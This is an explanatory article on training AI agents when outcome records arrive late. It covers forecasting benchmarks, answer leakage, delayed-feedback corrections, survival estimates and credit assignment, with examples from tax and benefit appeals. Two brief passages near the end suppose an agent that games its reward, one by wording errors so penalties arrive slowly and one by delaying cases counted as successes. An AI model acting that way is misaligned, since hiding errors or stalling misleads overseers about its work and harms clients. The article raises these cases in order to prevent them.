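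The 2025 study also compared the models with human bettors. Polymarket's prices, taken at the same moment as the forecasts, scored 0.151, much better than any model. The trained model's forecasts did sometimes contain information that the prices lacked. In a simulation where it bet on one share in every test question, it made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1.

The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or several weeks, and the resolver had to be confident of the answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow records, such as a benefit appeal that takes 37 weeks, or disputed ones, which another institution might overturn.

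### Company filings

The same team tried longer horizons in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). The paper used the risk descriptions that public companies must include in their reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A language model turned these into 6,109 questions. One asked whether the betting company DraftKings would disclose by the end of June 2025, almost eight months later, that a ban had made it stop taking bets in some state. Another language model looked for the answers in later filings.

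On 500 test questions, training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198, about level with GPT-5 at 0.199. A constant forecast equal to the share of training questions whose answer was "yes" scored 0.224, so more than a third of the improvement only brought the model up to the level of a constant. The rest reflects some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The model did best on legal and regulatory events, scoring 0.109, though on only 41 questions. Training made it slightly worse on revenue and sales.

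A question gets the answer "yes" only if the company itself discloses the event in a later filing, so an event that happens but goes unmentioned is labelled "no". The model is therefore forecasting whether the company will disclose an event, rather than whether the event will happen. A developer who used its forecasts to choose safe companies might favour secretive ones. *Future-as-Label* mostly avoids this flaw.

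### Lawsuits and the US Supreme Court

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 US civil cases that began between 1996 and 2022. They used a language model to extract facts from the case documents and a conventional statistical model to forecast, at each new document, whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability were right in 95–97% of cases, but only about one document in twenty produced such a forecast.

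A version given only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party, was right 58% of the time. Adding the text of the documents, the outcomes of similar cases, and the histories of the judges and law firms raised its accuracy by only three percentage points, with no improvement in the hardest cases.

Lera and colleagues' data also show that a model trained only on cases that finish quickly would see too few of the cases that are hard to predict. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the forecast, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1.10 when the three outcomes are equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.77 for the earliest documents and 0.88 for the latest. Among cases of the same length it barely changed over time, so the long cases had been hard to predict from the start.

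It isn't always clear when a record is complete. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) notes that a "final rejection" from the US patent office can still lead to a patent after revisions, so a developer who counts every final rejection as a failure will get some labels wrong. Waiting for certainty would keep the slowest applications out of the training data, because some have no final decision after two decades, according to *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024).

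Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on about a thousand US Supreme Court decisions from 2010 onwards and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. Given the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the hearing, the model predicted 82% of outcomes correctly. A website that collects human predictions was right 76% of the time, and always predicting that the court would reverse the lower court would have been right 73% of the time. The test covered 56 cases, so the model got five more right than it would have by always predicting reversal. It identified only 7 of the 15 cases in which the court upheld the lower court.

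*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term. It concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' skill. Much of their success in predicting individual justices came from relying on the justices' usual ideological alignment, and they predicted ideological splits in cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. A model can score well this way without understanding the case, and its forecasts would be little help to a lawyer choosing which argument to make.

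### Clinical trials

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that tests forecasts of drug trial results. Participants submit forecasts before a three-month window opens, and the platform scores the forecasts on trials whose first results appear during the window. It also offers two older test sets, one with results from after January 2025 and one with results from after August 2025.

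On the later set, the best language models reached 74% balanced accuracy at predicting whether a drug would do significantly better than its comparator, where guessing gets 50%. A small neural network trained on about 14,000 questions from past trials got 68%. At predicting whether a trial would meet its stated goal, the small network got 68% and the best language model got 63%. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the models tested had special training on trial results, so the comparison suggests that old records contain useful information that even large general-purpose models hadn't learned.

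### When the answer leaks

All of these results depend on hiding the outcome from the model. If the answer leaks into the test, the model looks better than it is. A leak in training is worse, because training then rewards recalling or finding the answer more than working it out.

The answer may have been in the model's original training data. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by training only on events that resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. A model can also memorise outcomes while it learns to forecast. The 2025 study used each question once, in date order, because repeating questions caused severe overfitting.

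Wang and colleagues deliberately tested Claude Opus 4.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, on trials whose results came out after January 2025. It scored 70 at predicting whether trials met their goals, on a measure similar to balanced accuracy, but only 54 on a later set, which it could not have seen. They take this drop as a sign of possible contamination. However, GPT-5, which they don't list as contaminated, fell from 65 to 52 between the same two sets. The later questions were probably harder, and memory can explain only a small part of Opus's decline.

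Documents can carry the wrong date, or reveal a result before the official record does. Trial registries sometimes publish results years after a company or conference has announced them, so hiding the registry entry doesn't always hide the result. Wang and colleagues used two language models, a search engine and several medical databases to look for earlier mentions of the results. They then checked 50 of the trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each. The only earlier mention they found in this check was for one of them, a LinkedIn post with a blurry photo of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results.

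The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose that in June a developer collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?" The only ones already resolved are those where the event has happened, so the answer is always "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed. An agent's developer could make a similar mistake by collecting all the recent appeals that already have a ruling, because those are the appeals that were decided quickly.

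A subtler problem is that some training cases may end after the test period begins. *Future-as-Label* separates its questions by cutoff date, so a training question from late January could resolve in mid-February, after the test has started. Lera and colleagues split their lawsuits by starting date, which allows much longer overlaps. A change in the law could then affect both sets, and the model would learn about it from training outcomes that nobody could have known at the time of the test forecasts. Stiglitz held out a whole Supreme Court term because cases in the same term share such influences. The 2025 study required every training question to resolve before the first test forecast. This is the safest rule, but it makes the training cases older when records take a long time to complete. With benefit appeals, most of them would be at least 37 weeks older than the first test case.

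Legal data can also leak the result to a model. A divided court may take longer to decide, so the date of a decision can be a clue to its result. When Stiglitz restricted an older model to information available at the hearing, its accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, a difference of one case. The court's own account of the facts, which Lera and colleagues say many studies use as an input, is a bigger worry. A judge writes it after hearing the evidence, often already knowing the result. A model that predicts well from that account may do much worse with the messy file a lawyer has at the start.

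### Forecasting a ruling and winning one

Even without leaked information, a forecaster learns what usually happens to cases of a certain kind, which may have little to do with what an agent can change. Lera and colleagues found that the most useful inputs were the outcomes of similar earlier cases, followed by the types of party, the court and the amount of damages claimed. An agent can't change whether its client is a company or an individual. It can claim less money, but that won't help if small claims succeed more often because they tend to be simpler.

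Reinforcement learning on past cases doesn't by itself teach a model how to get better outcomes. *JPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a language model for predicting the law applied, the charge and the sentence in Chinese criminal cases, and for complete and consistent reasoning. A model that did this perfectly could tell a defendant what to expect, but it would have had no practice at getting the defendant a better result.

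To learn that, a developer needs records that include what the lawyer or adviser did. Statisticians call these logged decisions. Each one contains a case $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a ruling $z_i$. Importance weighting can then estimate how often a new policy would have won:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, z_i$$

The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ here is the advisers' habits.

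Suppose that advisers obtained a consultant's letter in 20% of 1,000 appeals and the agent would obtain one in 60%. The weights are then 3 and 0.5, as before. The win rates are invented.

| | Appeals | Wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a letter | 200 | 150 (75%) | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 450 |
| Without a letter | 800 | 440 (55%) | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 | | 670 |

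The agent would win an estimated 67% of appeals, compared with the advisers' 59%. If the advisers had chosen at random whom to get letters for, this would be a good estimate, and the developer would have learned something about winning appeals without filing any.

But the same table could arise if letters made no difference. Perhaps 475 of the claims were strong and won 80% of the time, while 525 were weak and won 40% of the time, with or without a letter. The advisers could tell which were which, and got letters for 175 strong claims and only 25 weak ones. That gives the same number of wins in each row. The agent would then win 59% of its appeals, and the extra letters would waste the consultants' time.

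If the files record how strong each claim was, the developer can calculate the weights separately for strong and weak claims, which gives the correct estimate of 59%. But the estimate is less reliable, because each of the 25 weak claims with a letter now has a weight of 12.6. As with the bail judges, weighting can't help if the advisers judged strength from something that isn't in the files, such as how the claimant came across in an interview. Training the agent to copy winning submissions wouldn't avoid the problem either. A quarter of the winning appeals have a letter, compared with a fifth of all appeals, so the agent would learn to ask for more letters.

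The logs contain no rulings on text the agent would write, so the developer can only compare broader choices that advisers also make, such as whether to get a letter or which legal ground to argue. Even then, the estimate assumes that the agent carries out the choice about as well as the advisers did.

Random assignment in past cases helps train an agent only if it varies something the agent would control. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignment of US patent applications to examiners as effectively random within each field of technology. This lets researchers measure how much examiners differ, but it doesn't show whether a better-written application would have succeeded. A charity that randomly assigned claimants to advisers with different habits would produce more useful records for training an agent.

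Another option is to simulate the body that records the outcome. Jang and colleagues had 14 simulated examiners, all based on one language model with different settings, decide the same 100 patent cases. Raising an examiner's strictness from 0.5 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1 reduced the share of favourable decisions from 41.6% to 8.0%. In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one simulated examiner agreed with the real decision on appeal, but almost any decision would have found a match, because one type of examiner was favourable 99.5% of the time and another only 7% of the time. A developer could give such examiners several drafts of the same application and reward the agent for the most successful one. The agent would then learn to write applications that a language model approves, which a patent office might still refuse.

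Old rulings can still make training on live appeals more efficient. A forecaster trained on them can use the refusal letter and medical history to estimate, before the agent does anything, how likely the claimant would be to win with an ordinary adviser. The developer can then use that estimate as the baseline $b$ instead of the national win rate. If the forecast is 90%, the agent scores +0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss, so it gets little credit for winning an appeal that an ordinary adviser would very likely have won.

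## Learning while some records are still outstanding

When an agent is trained on live cases, some records will still be outstanding at any moment, and the developer has to decide how to count those cases. If only failures leave a record, counting every case without one as a success may mislabel failures that have not been recorded yet.

### No penalty yet

Suppose an agent prepares tax returns for small firms, and a return fails if the tax authority later records a penalty for an error in it. Suppose also that 10% of returns eventually fail, and that their record lag is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months. A return that will fail but has no penalty yet then has the same chance of getting one in the next month, however long it has already waited. After $t$ months, the maturity (the share of eventual penalties already recorded) is $F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/12}$, and the share of all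 returns with a penalty is $0.1 \times F(t)$.

| Months since filing | Returns with a penalty | Chance that a return without one will still get one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 24 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 36 | 9.5% | 0.6% |

Suppose the developer compares two equally good agents, having followed the older agent's returns for 24 months and the newer agent's for 6. The newer agent appears to fail less than half as often (3.9% versus 8.6%). The same error can distort training. If the developer uses the older agent's apparent success rate of 0.914 as the baseline, the newer agent's returns receive an average reward of 0.961, so training reinforces whatever the newer agent happens to do, including any bad habits.

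Comparing returns of the same age avoids this problem, since both agents have a failure rate of 3.9% at six months. This comparison is often enough to rank two agents if penalties reach both at the same speed. But it doesn't measure the eventual failure rate, and it leaves out what happened to the older returns after six months.

### Modelling whether and when

Online advertisers have worked on this problem for years. Many want to pay only for a "conversion", such as a purchase, which can happen up to a month after someone sees the ad. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Olivier Chapelle (2014) proposed training two models together, one to predict whether a conversion will happen and one to predict how long it will take.

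In the tax example, let $p(x)$ be the probability that a return with features $x$ eventually fails, and let $\lambda(x)$ be the rate at which penalties arrive for failing returns, so that their mean lag is $1/\lambda(x)$. If a penalty arrived after $d$ months, the return was a failure and its lag was $d$, which has likelihood

$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x) d}$$

If a return has no penalty after $t$ months, either it will never get one or the penalty is still to come. The likelihood adds the two possibilities:

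$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x) t}$$

Taking logs and summing over all the returns gives the quantity that training maximises:

$$\sum_{\text{penalty}} \bigl[\log p(x_i) + \log \lambda(x_i) - \lambda(x_i) d_i\bigr] + \sum_{\text{no penalty}} \log\bigl[1 - p(x_j) + p(x_j) e^{-\lambda(x_j) t_j}\bigr]$$

The second sum gives each outstanding return an influence that grows with its age. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is

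$$-\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - p + p e^{-\lambda t}}$$

This is zero for a return filed today, so that return doesn't affect the estimated failure rate. For a very old return it approaches $-1/(1-p)$, the same as for a confirmed success. With the numbers above, a return that has gone six months without a penalty lowers the estimate 37% as strongly as a confirmed success, and one that has gone 24 months does so 85% as strongly. Once training ends, the developer keeps the model of $p$ and can discard the model of the lag.

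The method needs some cases with long follow-up. Suppose the developer has only 1,000 returns, all six months old. If 10% eventually fail with a mean lag of 12 months, the developer can expect about 22 penalties in the first three months and 17 in the next three. If 20% eventually fail with a mean lag of 27 months, it can expect about 21 and 19. With one sample of that size, no statistical method could reliably distinguish between these two possibilities, although one failure rate is double the other.

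The exponential curve is also a poor fit for many real delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the distribution of delays differs between advertisers, has a long tail, can change over time and often follows no standard formula. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, had trouble getting Chapelle's model to converge on data from the shopping site Taobao. Court delays would probably fit the exponential even worse, because a ruling can't arrive before the earliest hearing date and many cases end at a procedural deadline. A developer can keep the derivation and replace $e^{-\lambda t}$ with $1 - F(t \mid x)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of delays estimated from old cases.

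### Waiting, correcting and reweighting

Many systems avoid a joint model of this kind. The most obvious alternative is a fixed waiting window, in which the developer ignores each return until it reaches a certain age, then takes its record as final. In the tax example, a window long enough to catch 90% of penalties would last 28 months, and returns with slower penalties would still count as successes. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) found that labelling about 90% of clicks correctly meant waiting at least two weeks in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. By then the data can be out of date. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reported that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the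 model could be very damaging. Tax law changes more slowly than ad campaigns, so a tax agent's developer could wait much longer, though perhaps not 28 months.

Ktena and colleagues used provisional negatives instead. Each ad entered the training data as "not clicked" when it appeared, and entered again as "clicked" if a click followed. If the developer of the tax agent did this, 100 returns with 10 eventual penalties would produce 110 entries, of which 9.1% would be failures. If $b$ is the failure rate among the entries, the true rate is

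$$p = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

which is 10% here. The Twitter researchers tried applying this formula to the model's output and, separately, reweighting the entries during training. In a week of live tests, both methods raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55% over an uncorrected model, although the tests ignored advertisers' budgets. A different correction that had matched them on stored data became unstable after two days.

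The formula assumes that late failures enter the data in proportion to new cases. That isn't true of a single batch of returns filed six months ago, which has produced only 39 penalties per 1,000, so the formula gives 3.9%, the same as the naive count. The assumption also fails when the workload grows. If the agent's workload doubles every year, the penalties arriving today come from a time when it filed fewer returns. Only 5.9 penalties will arrive for every 100 new returns, so the formula will give 5.9% however long the system runs.

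Updating a model on provisional labels that nobody corrects can be worse than not updating it. Chen and colleagues replayed the Criteo data hour by hour, starting with a model trained on earlier clicks. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random click that converted above a random click that didn't. Updating the model on uncorrected labels lowered its AUC from 0.831 to 0.810, while updating it on the true labels would have raised it to 0.850. When they counted only purchases made within a day, the uncorrected updates helped, because fewer of the labels were wrong. Their method, which estimates how many provisional negatives are false, reached 0.841 on the full 30-day version. An agent whose penalties take a year is much closer to the 30-day case, so its developer should check that live updates work better than leaving the model alone.

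Importance weighting corrects for failures that have not been recorded yet. Yasui and colleagues weight each recorded conversion by $1/F$, the inverse of its maturity, and each case without one by the probability that it will never have one. For 1,000 tax returns after six months, the weights are 2.54 and 0.937. The 39 penalties then count as about 100 and the 961 other returns as about 900, which gives the correct penalty rate of 10%. To estimate the weights, the developer picks an earlier cutoff date and checks which failures had been recorded by then and which were recorded later.

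In a 14-day live test, the weighted model produced 31% more conversions than an uncorrected one but spent 28% more, so the cost of each conversion barely changed. The uncorrected model had bid too little for ads because it underestimated people's chances of buying. Most of the gain came from bidding more rather than choosing better ads, so it would not carry over to an agent whose developer wants better decisions at the same cost.

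Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, train a second model to predict the probability $w$ that a case without a record will still get one. The main model then learns from fractional labels based on $w$. A six-month-old tax return without a penalty would count as 6.3% failure and 93.7% success. They prove that training on these labels is unbiased if $w$ is exact.

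The correction model is also trained as if data collection had stopped at an earlier, pretend date, so it can't predict failures that take longer to appear than any in its training data. Suppose the tax developer sets the pretend date three months back. The model learns how many six-month-old returns get a penalty in the next three months, and counts returns penalized later as successes. The corrected failure rate is 5.3%, the same as the rate at nine months. An earlier pretend date would catch more of the slow penalties but would train the model on older returns. For the Criteo data, the best pretend date was about a week back.

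Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 6.4 million clicks from Criteo. A model trained on the true labels had a higher AUC than one trained on the labels as they stood, and they measured how much of that gap each method closed. Chapelle's model closed 20–24%, the importance weights of Yasui and colleagues closed 45–55%, and the learned correction closed 74–84%. However, researchers often do well in tests of their own methods, and Xue, Yang and Zhai (2026) found inconsistent results across the 99 papers they reviewed in *Conversion rate prediction in online advertising*. So a developer with court or tax records should test several corrections on old cases before choosing one.

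### What late labels cost even when they are right

Delayed labels harm a model even when they are all correct, because the world changes while the developer waits. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with four streams of images. At each step a model classified a new batch of images, then trained on correct labels for a batch from 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps earlier.

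Accuracy fell as the delay grew, but rarely at a constant rate. When the model had to guess where photographs were taken, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps, and about half of that drop came from the first 10 steps. On a dataset of landmarks, nearly all of the drop came from the first 10 steps. On satellite images, which changed more slowly, the drop was spread more evenly. If accuracy on a court's records falls as it did on the landmarks, cutting a long delay by a third might improve the agent very little.

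Twelve existing methods for learning from the new images before their labels arrived almost never beat simply training on the late labels with the same computing budget. A simpler method, training on old labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones, often worked better. It recovered 87–100% of the lost accuracy for landmarks but only 16–33% for the location dataset.

It recovered almost nothing for yearbook portraits. Men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s, so the older portraits were little help with the new ones. This stream was also short, and the longest delay was about a third of its length. Accuracy at that delay was 34 percentage points lower than with no delay. A benefits agent could face a similar problem after a change in the law. If its first rulings under the new law take 37 weeks, no selection of old rulings will show how tribunals apply that law.

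Banks face a further delay because they check each new model before using it. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, studied about 1.1 million transactions at BGL BNP Paribas, where labels take about 10 days to arrive and deployment takes another 28. They tested many rules for deciding when to retrain a model. Ignoring the delays overstated the benefit of retraining by up to 40% and changed which rule performed best. When they applied the same delays to a separate dataset of electricity prices, no retraining rule beat keeping the original model.

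A developer who tests a training method on old cases should hide each record until the date it arrived, and then use the version that existed on that date.

### Grading an agent before its cases finish

For evaluation, the developer can often estimate a survival curve, which shows the share of cases still without an adverse record at each age, instead of predicting individual cases. Suppose the tax agent filed 1,000 returns 18 months ago, 1,000 a year ago and 1,000 six months ago. At each age, the developer uses only the returns that have been observed for at least that long.

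| Age of the return | Returns without a penalty at the start | New penalties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 3,000 | 118 | 3.9% |
| 6–12 months | 1,921 | 48 | 2.5% |
| 12–18 months | 937 | 15 | 1.6% |

The estimated share of returns that reach 18 months without a penalty is the product of the shares that get through each period:

$$(1 - 0.039)(1 - 0.025)(1 - 0.016) = 0.922$$

So the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that about 7.8% of returns fail within 18 months. The raw count gives 181 failures out of 3,000, or 6.0%, because it counts the newer returns as if their outcomes were final. The Kaplan–Meier method needs no assumption about the shape of the lag, but it gives no information about failures after 18 months.

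The estimate assumes that the three batches are alike. Only the oldest batch covers the last period, so if the developer has since replaced the agent, the end of the curve describes the old agent. It also assumes that returns don't leave the sample for reasons connected with their outcome. If clients who expect a penalty switch to another accountant and the developer loses track of them, the agent will look better than it is.

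Tribunal cases need a different calculation, because they can end in either a win or a loss. Suppose 100 appeals get their rulings in two equal-odds batches, with 20 wins and 20 losses at six months, then 30 wins and 30 losses at twelve. The true win rate is 50%. A developer who applies the method above to wins, and treats each loss as a case that has merely left the sample, gets

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{100}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{30}{60}\right) = 60\%$$

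The developer should multiply the share of appeals still open at each date by the share of those won on that date, then add up the results. This gives $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 50\%$. It is a mistake to assume that the lost appeals could still have been won.

Grading only the cases that have finished can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's appeals are straightforward, take 20 weeks and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are contested, take 60 weeks and succeed 40% of the time. After 37 weeks, a new agent has a win rate of 80%, which will fall to 60% as its contested appeals finish. An older agent's rate is already 60%, so the developer might replace it with a new one even though the two are equally skilled.

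Waiting until the agent has worked for years doesn't always remove this bias. If the number of appeals doubles every year, straightforward appeals will be over-represented among this month's rulings, because they were filed more recently than the others, in a busier period. The win rate among the month's rulings would be 65%. The developer should group cases by the date the agent acted, not the date of the ruling, and report how many in each group are still outstanding.

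Developers may replace a model before they know how well it did. If the tax agent's developer uses each model for six months, only 21% of a model's eventual penalties will have arrived by the time it is replaced. The developer would have to wait about two more years to see 90% of them. Those late records are still useful for studying choices that the new model also makes, such as whether to claim a disputed deduction. They can also show how well an earlier measurement predicts the final record. But a developer can't use them to find out by next month whether the new model is better.

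A developer can make late records more useful by keeping a frozen copy of an old model and giving it a small random share of new cases. When the records arrive, the developer can compare the old and current models on cases from the same period, without guessing how much the law or the tax authority changed. Some clients will get what is probably the worse model, so this method suits routine cases better than asylum appeals.

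### From purchases to judgments

The calculation that adjusts for outstanding records is the same for purchases and court judgments, but the published gains come from systems with millions of clicks. If the tax agent has filed only 1,000 returns, the weighted estimate of its failure rate after six months has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a 10% failure rate from 8% with any confidence.

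In the Criteo advertising data, a purchase counts only if it comes within 30 days of the click, so every label is final after 30 days and researchers can test their corrections against true labels. Court records often have no such cut-off. A developer can impose one, as the Ministry of Justice does for reoffending, but later failures may still matter to the people affected.

Two papers from 2026 deal with more complicated records. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* appears from its title to extend the problem from whether someone buys to how much they spend, which is closer to predicting the size of a benefit award. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* covers successive delays, as when a customer buys something and later gets a refund. A ruling that a higher court may overturn has the same structure.

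Corrections for delay can fail when the lag depends on the outcome. Suppose an agent will win 60 of 100 appeals, and tribunals announce wins faster than losses. After 37 weeks, 70% of the wins and 50% of the losses have arrived, so the developer sees 42 wins and 20 losses, an apparent win rate of 68%. Dividing both counts by 0.62, the share of all decisions that have arrived, leaves the win rate at 68%. The developer has to divide each count by the share for that outcome, which gives $42/0.7 = 60$ wins and $20/0.5 = 40$ losses. The developer can estimate these shares from old cases if tribunals still work at the same pace.

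An agent that changes the lag itself is harder to correct for. Suppose a new tax agent makes as many errors as the old one but describes them so that the authority takes twice as long to notice them. After six months, only 2.2% of its returns have a penalty. If the developer corrects this using the old agent's maturity, the estimate is 5.6%, but the true rate is still 10%. Training on such estimates would reward the agent for hiding its errors, even though the developer had corrected for delay.

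Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback*, address this by estimating a separate outcome probability and a separate lag for each action. Their likelihood is otherwise the same as Chapelle's. They prove that the effect of an action on the eventual outcome can be recovered if the data include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result, the length of follow-up is unrelated to the outcome, and follow-up is long enough to include the slowest responses to each action.

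In a simulation where the action made people respond faster, a method that accounts for delay had an error of 0.011 in its estimate of the average effect, compared with 0.108 for a similar method that ignored delay. When follow-up was long enough to catch nearly every response, the two methods performed about equally well. The first method was also used to choose how many notifications to send in a 14-day test with more than a billion users on Douyin, a video app. It reduced the number of people who switched notifications off by about 0.26%. That is a small gain, but people usually react to a notification within days, so the test could follow many of them long enough to see their response.

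A newly trained agent can't meet the condition on follow-up, because nobody has yet seen how its slowest cases end. The developer can still look for warning signs, such as fewer penalties in the first few months with no visible improvement in the returns. In tribunal work, the developer can count the adjournments and extensions that the agent requests.

If the developer counts outstanding cases as successes, the agent has an incentive to delay. Counting them as failures encourages it to rush, perhaps by persuading a client to accept a poor settlement. Giving no reward until the record arrives avoids both problems, but it keeps slow cases out of training until then. That drawback is probably worth accepting for cases in which the agent itself asked for more time.

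## Assigning credit to actions taken long before the record

When a ruling arrives, the developer has to work out which of the agent's actions to reinforce. This is hard both because one ruling covers everything the agent did in the case, possibly hundreds of actions, and because it comes months after those actions.

When an agent edits software for hundreds of steps and then runs the tests, the result comes within seconds but doesn't show which edits mattered. When an agent makes only one choice per appeal, such as which legal ground to enter on the form, the ruling clearly concerns that choice but takes 37 weeks. An agent that prepares the whole appeal has both problems, and they need different remedies. A faster tribunal would shorten the wait, but developers would still need a way to divide credit among the agent's actions, because the ruling wouldn't show which of its questions won the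 case.

### One result for hundreds of actions

Zhang (2026) surveys credit assignment for language models in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and reports that agents' tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens. A record that shows only a win or a loss provides at most one bit of information about all those turns.

Suppose an agent wins half its appeals, and one of its choices raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. With a baseline of 0.5, that choice gets a credit of +0.5 in every won appeal and −0.5 in every lost one. Its average credit is only +0.005, so the noise in each case is 100 times the signal. The average still has a 46% chance of being negative after 100 appeals that include the choice, and a 16% chance after 10,000. Meanwhile, training also randomly strengthens or weakens habits that have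 no effect on the outcome.

Comparing whole policies is easier, because they can differ by more, but it still takes many cases. To tell a win rate of 50% from one of 55%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

appeals for each policy. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 each, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000. A charity that files 100 appeals a week and splits them between two agents would need 31 weeks to file enough for the 5-point comparison. It would then wait most of a year for the last rulings.

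The problem is worse when an agent must get every part of a task right. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a task has $n$ parts and the agent gets each right with probability $p$, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. At $p = 0.9$, the agent completes 35% of 10-part tasks but only 0.5% of 50-part tasks, and it needs about 68 times as many attempts at the 50-part tasks for an equally clear gradient. But a claimant can win a benefit appeal despite several poor steps. A developer training an agent on these appeals will see plenty of wins and losses, but each is weak evidence about any one step.

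### Discounting and changes in the forecast

The simplest way to divide credit is by time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that comes 300 steps later keeps only 5% of its value, so it has little effect on what the agent learns about early actions. Discounting reduces noise, but it assumes that late actions matter most. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) points out that time is only a heuristic for cause and effect. In an appeal, the first interview is more likely to decide the case than the formatting of the final bundle.

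Discounting by calendar time would also change the agent's objective. With a discount rate of 2% a week and the average waits reported by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a win would keep 49% of its value in a social security appeal and 29% in an asylum appeal. An agent that could choose its cases would therefore learn to avoid asylum appeals.

Temporal-difference learning uses a forecast instead. A second model, called a critic, estimates $V(s)$, the expected reward from state $s$, and each action gets the change that follows it:

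$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In an invented appeal with no discounting, where $V$ is the chance of winning, the credits might look like this.

| Step | Forecast before | Forecast after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with the claimant | 60% | 62% | +0.02 |
| Request that produces a consultant's letter | 62% | 80% | +0.18 |
| Submission that omits a symptom | 80% | 70% | −0.10 |
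| Hearing, which the claimant wins | 70% | 100% | +0.30 |

The credits add up to +0.40, the reward minus the starting forecast. Without the critic, every step would get +0.40, including the careless submission. A fixed baseline also works poorly for long tasks because the chance of success changes along the way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it could get worse as they allowed more turns. Their analysis shows that in extreme cases such a baseline adds more noise than it removes.

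The critic can learn its forecasts by classic temporal-difference learning, which moves each forecast towards the next one. Information about the final reward therefore travels back one step at a time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct a forecast can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Monte Carlo learning avoids this by training each forecast on the final result, but every chance event between the forecast and the result adds noise.

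*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that a critic can keep predicting final results well while becoming less reliable at ranking individual actions, especially those far from the end. Its method credits each action with the change in the predicted chance of success, but gives that change less weight when the critic is unreliable. This improved performance on five agent benchmarks.

Misleading documents are a further risk. If the agent files something impressive but irrelevant, the forecast rises and that step gets the credit, while a later step gets the blame when the forecast falls back. Crediting each action with the sum of all later changes in the forecast would cancel the error but bring back the noise.

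### Redistributing the final reward

RUDDER trains the forecaster on whole completed episodes, which turns much of the problem into ordinary supervised learning. The method works as follows.

1. Collect episodes whose final reward has arrived.
2. Train a recurrent network, which reads an episode in order and keeps a memory, to predict the final reward at every step.
3. Give each action the change in that prediction as its immediate reward.
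4. Add any remaining difference at the end, so that the total equals the original reward.

Because the totals match, Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policy stays the same even if the network divides the reward badly, so a bad division only slows learning.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" gives the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing and selling. Delivery costs come later and vary with the weather. A network trained on past deliveries can recognise bad weather and attribute the extra cost to it, which makes the cost of the brand itself easier to estimate. A developer might similarly separate the effect of a strict tribunal panel from the effect of a submission.

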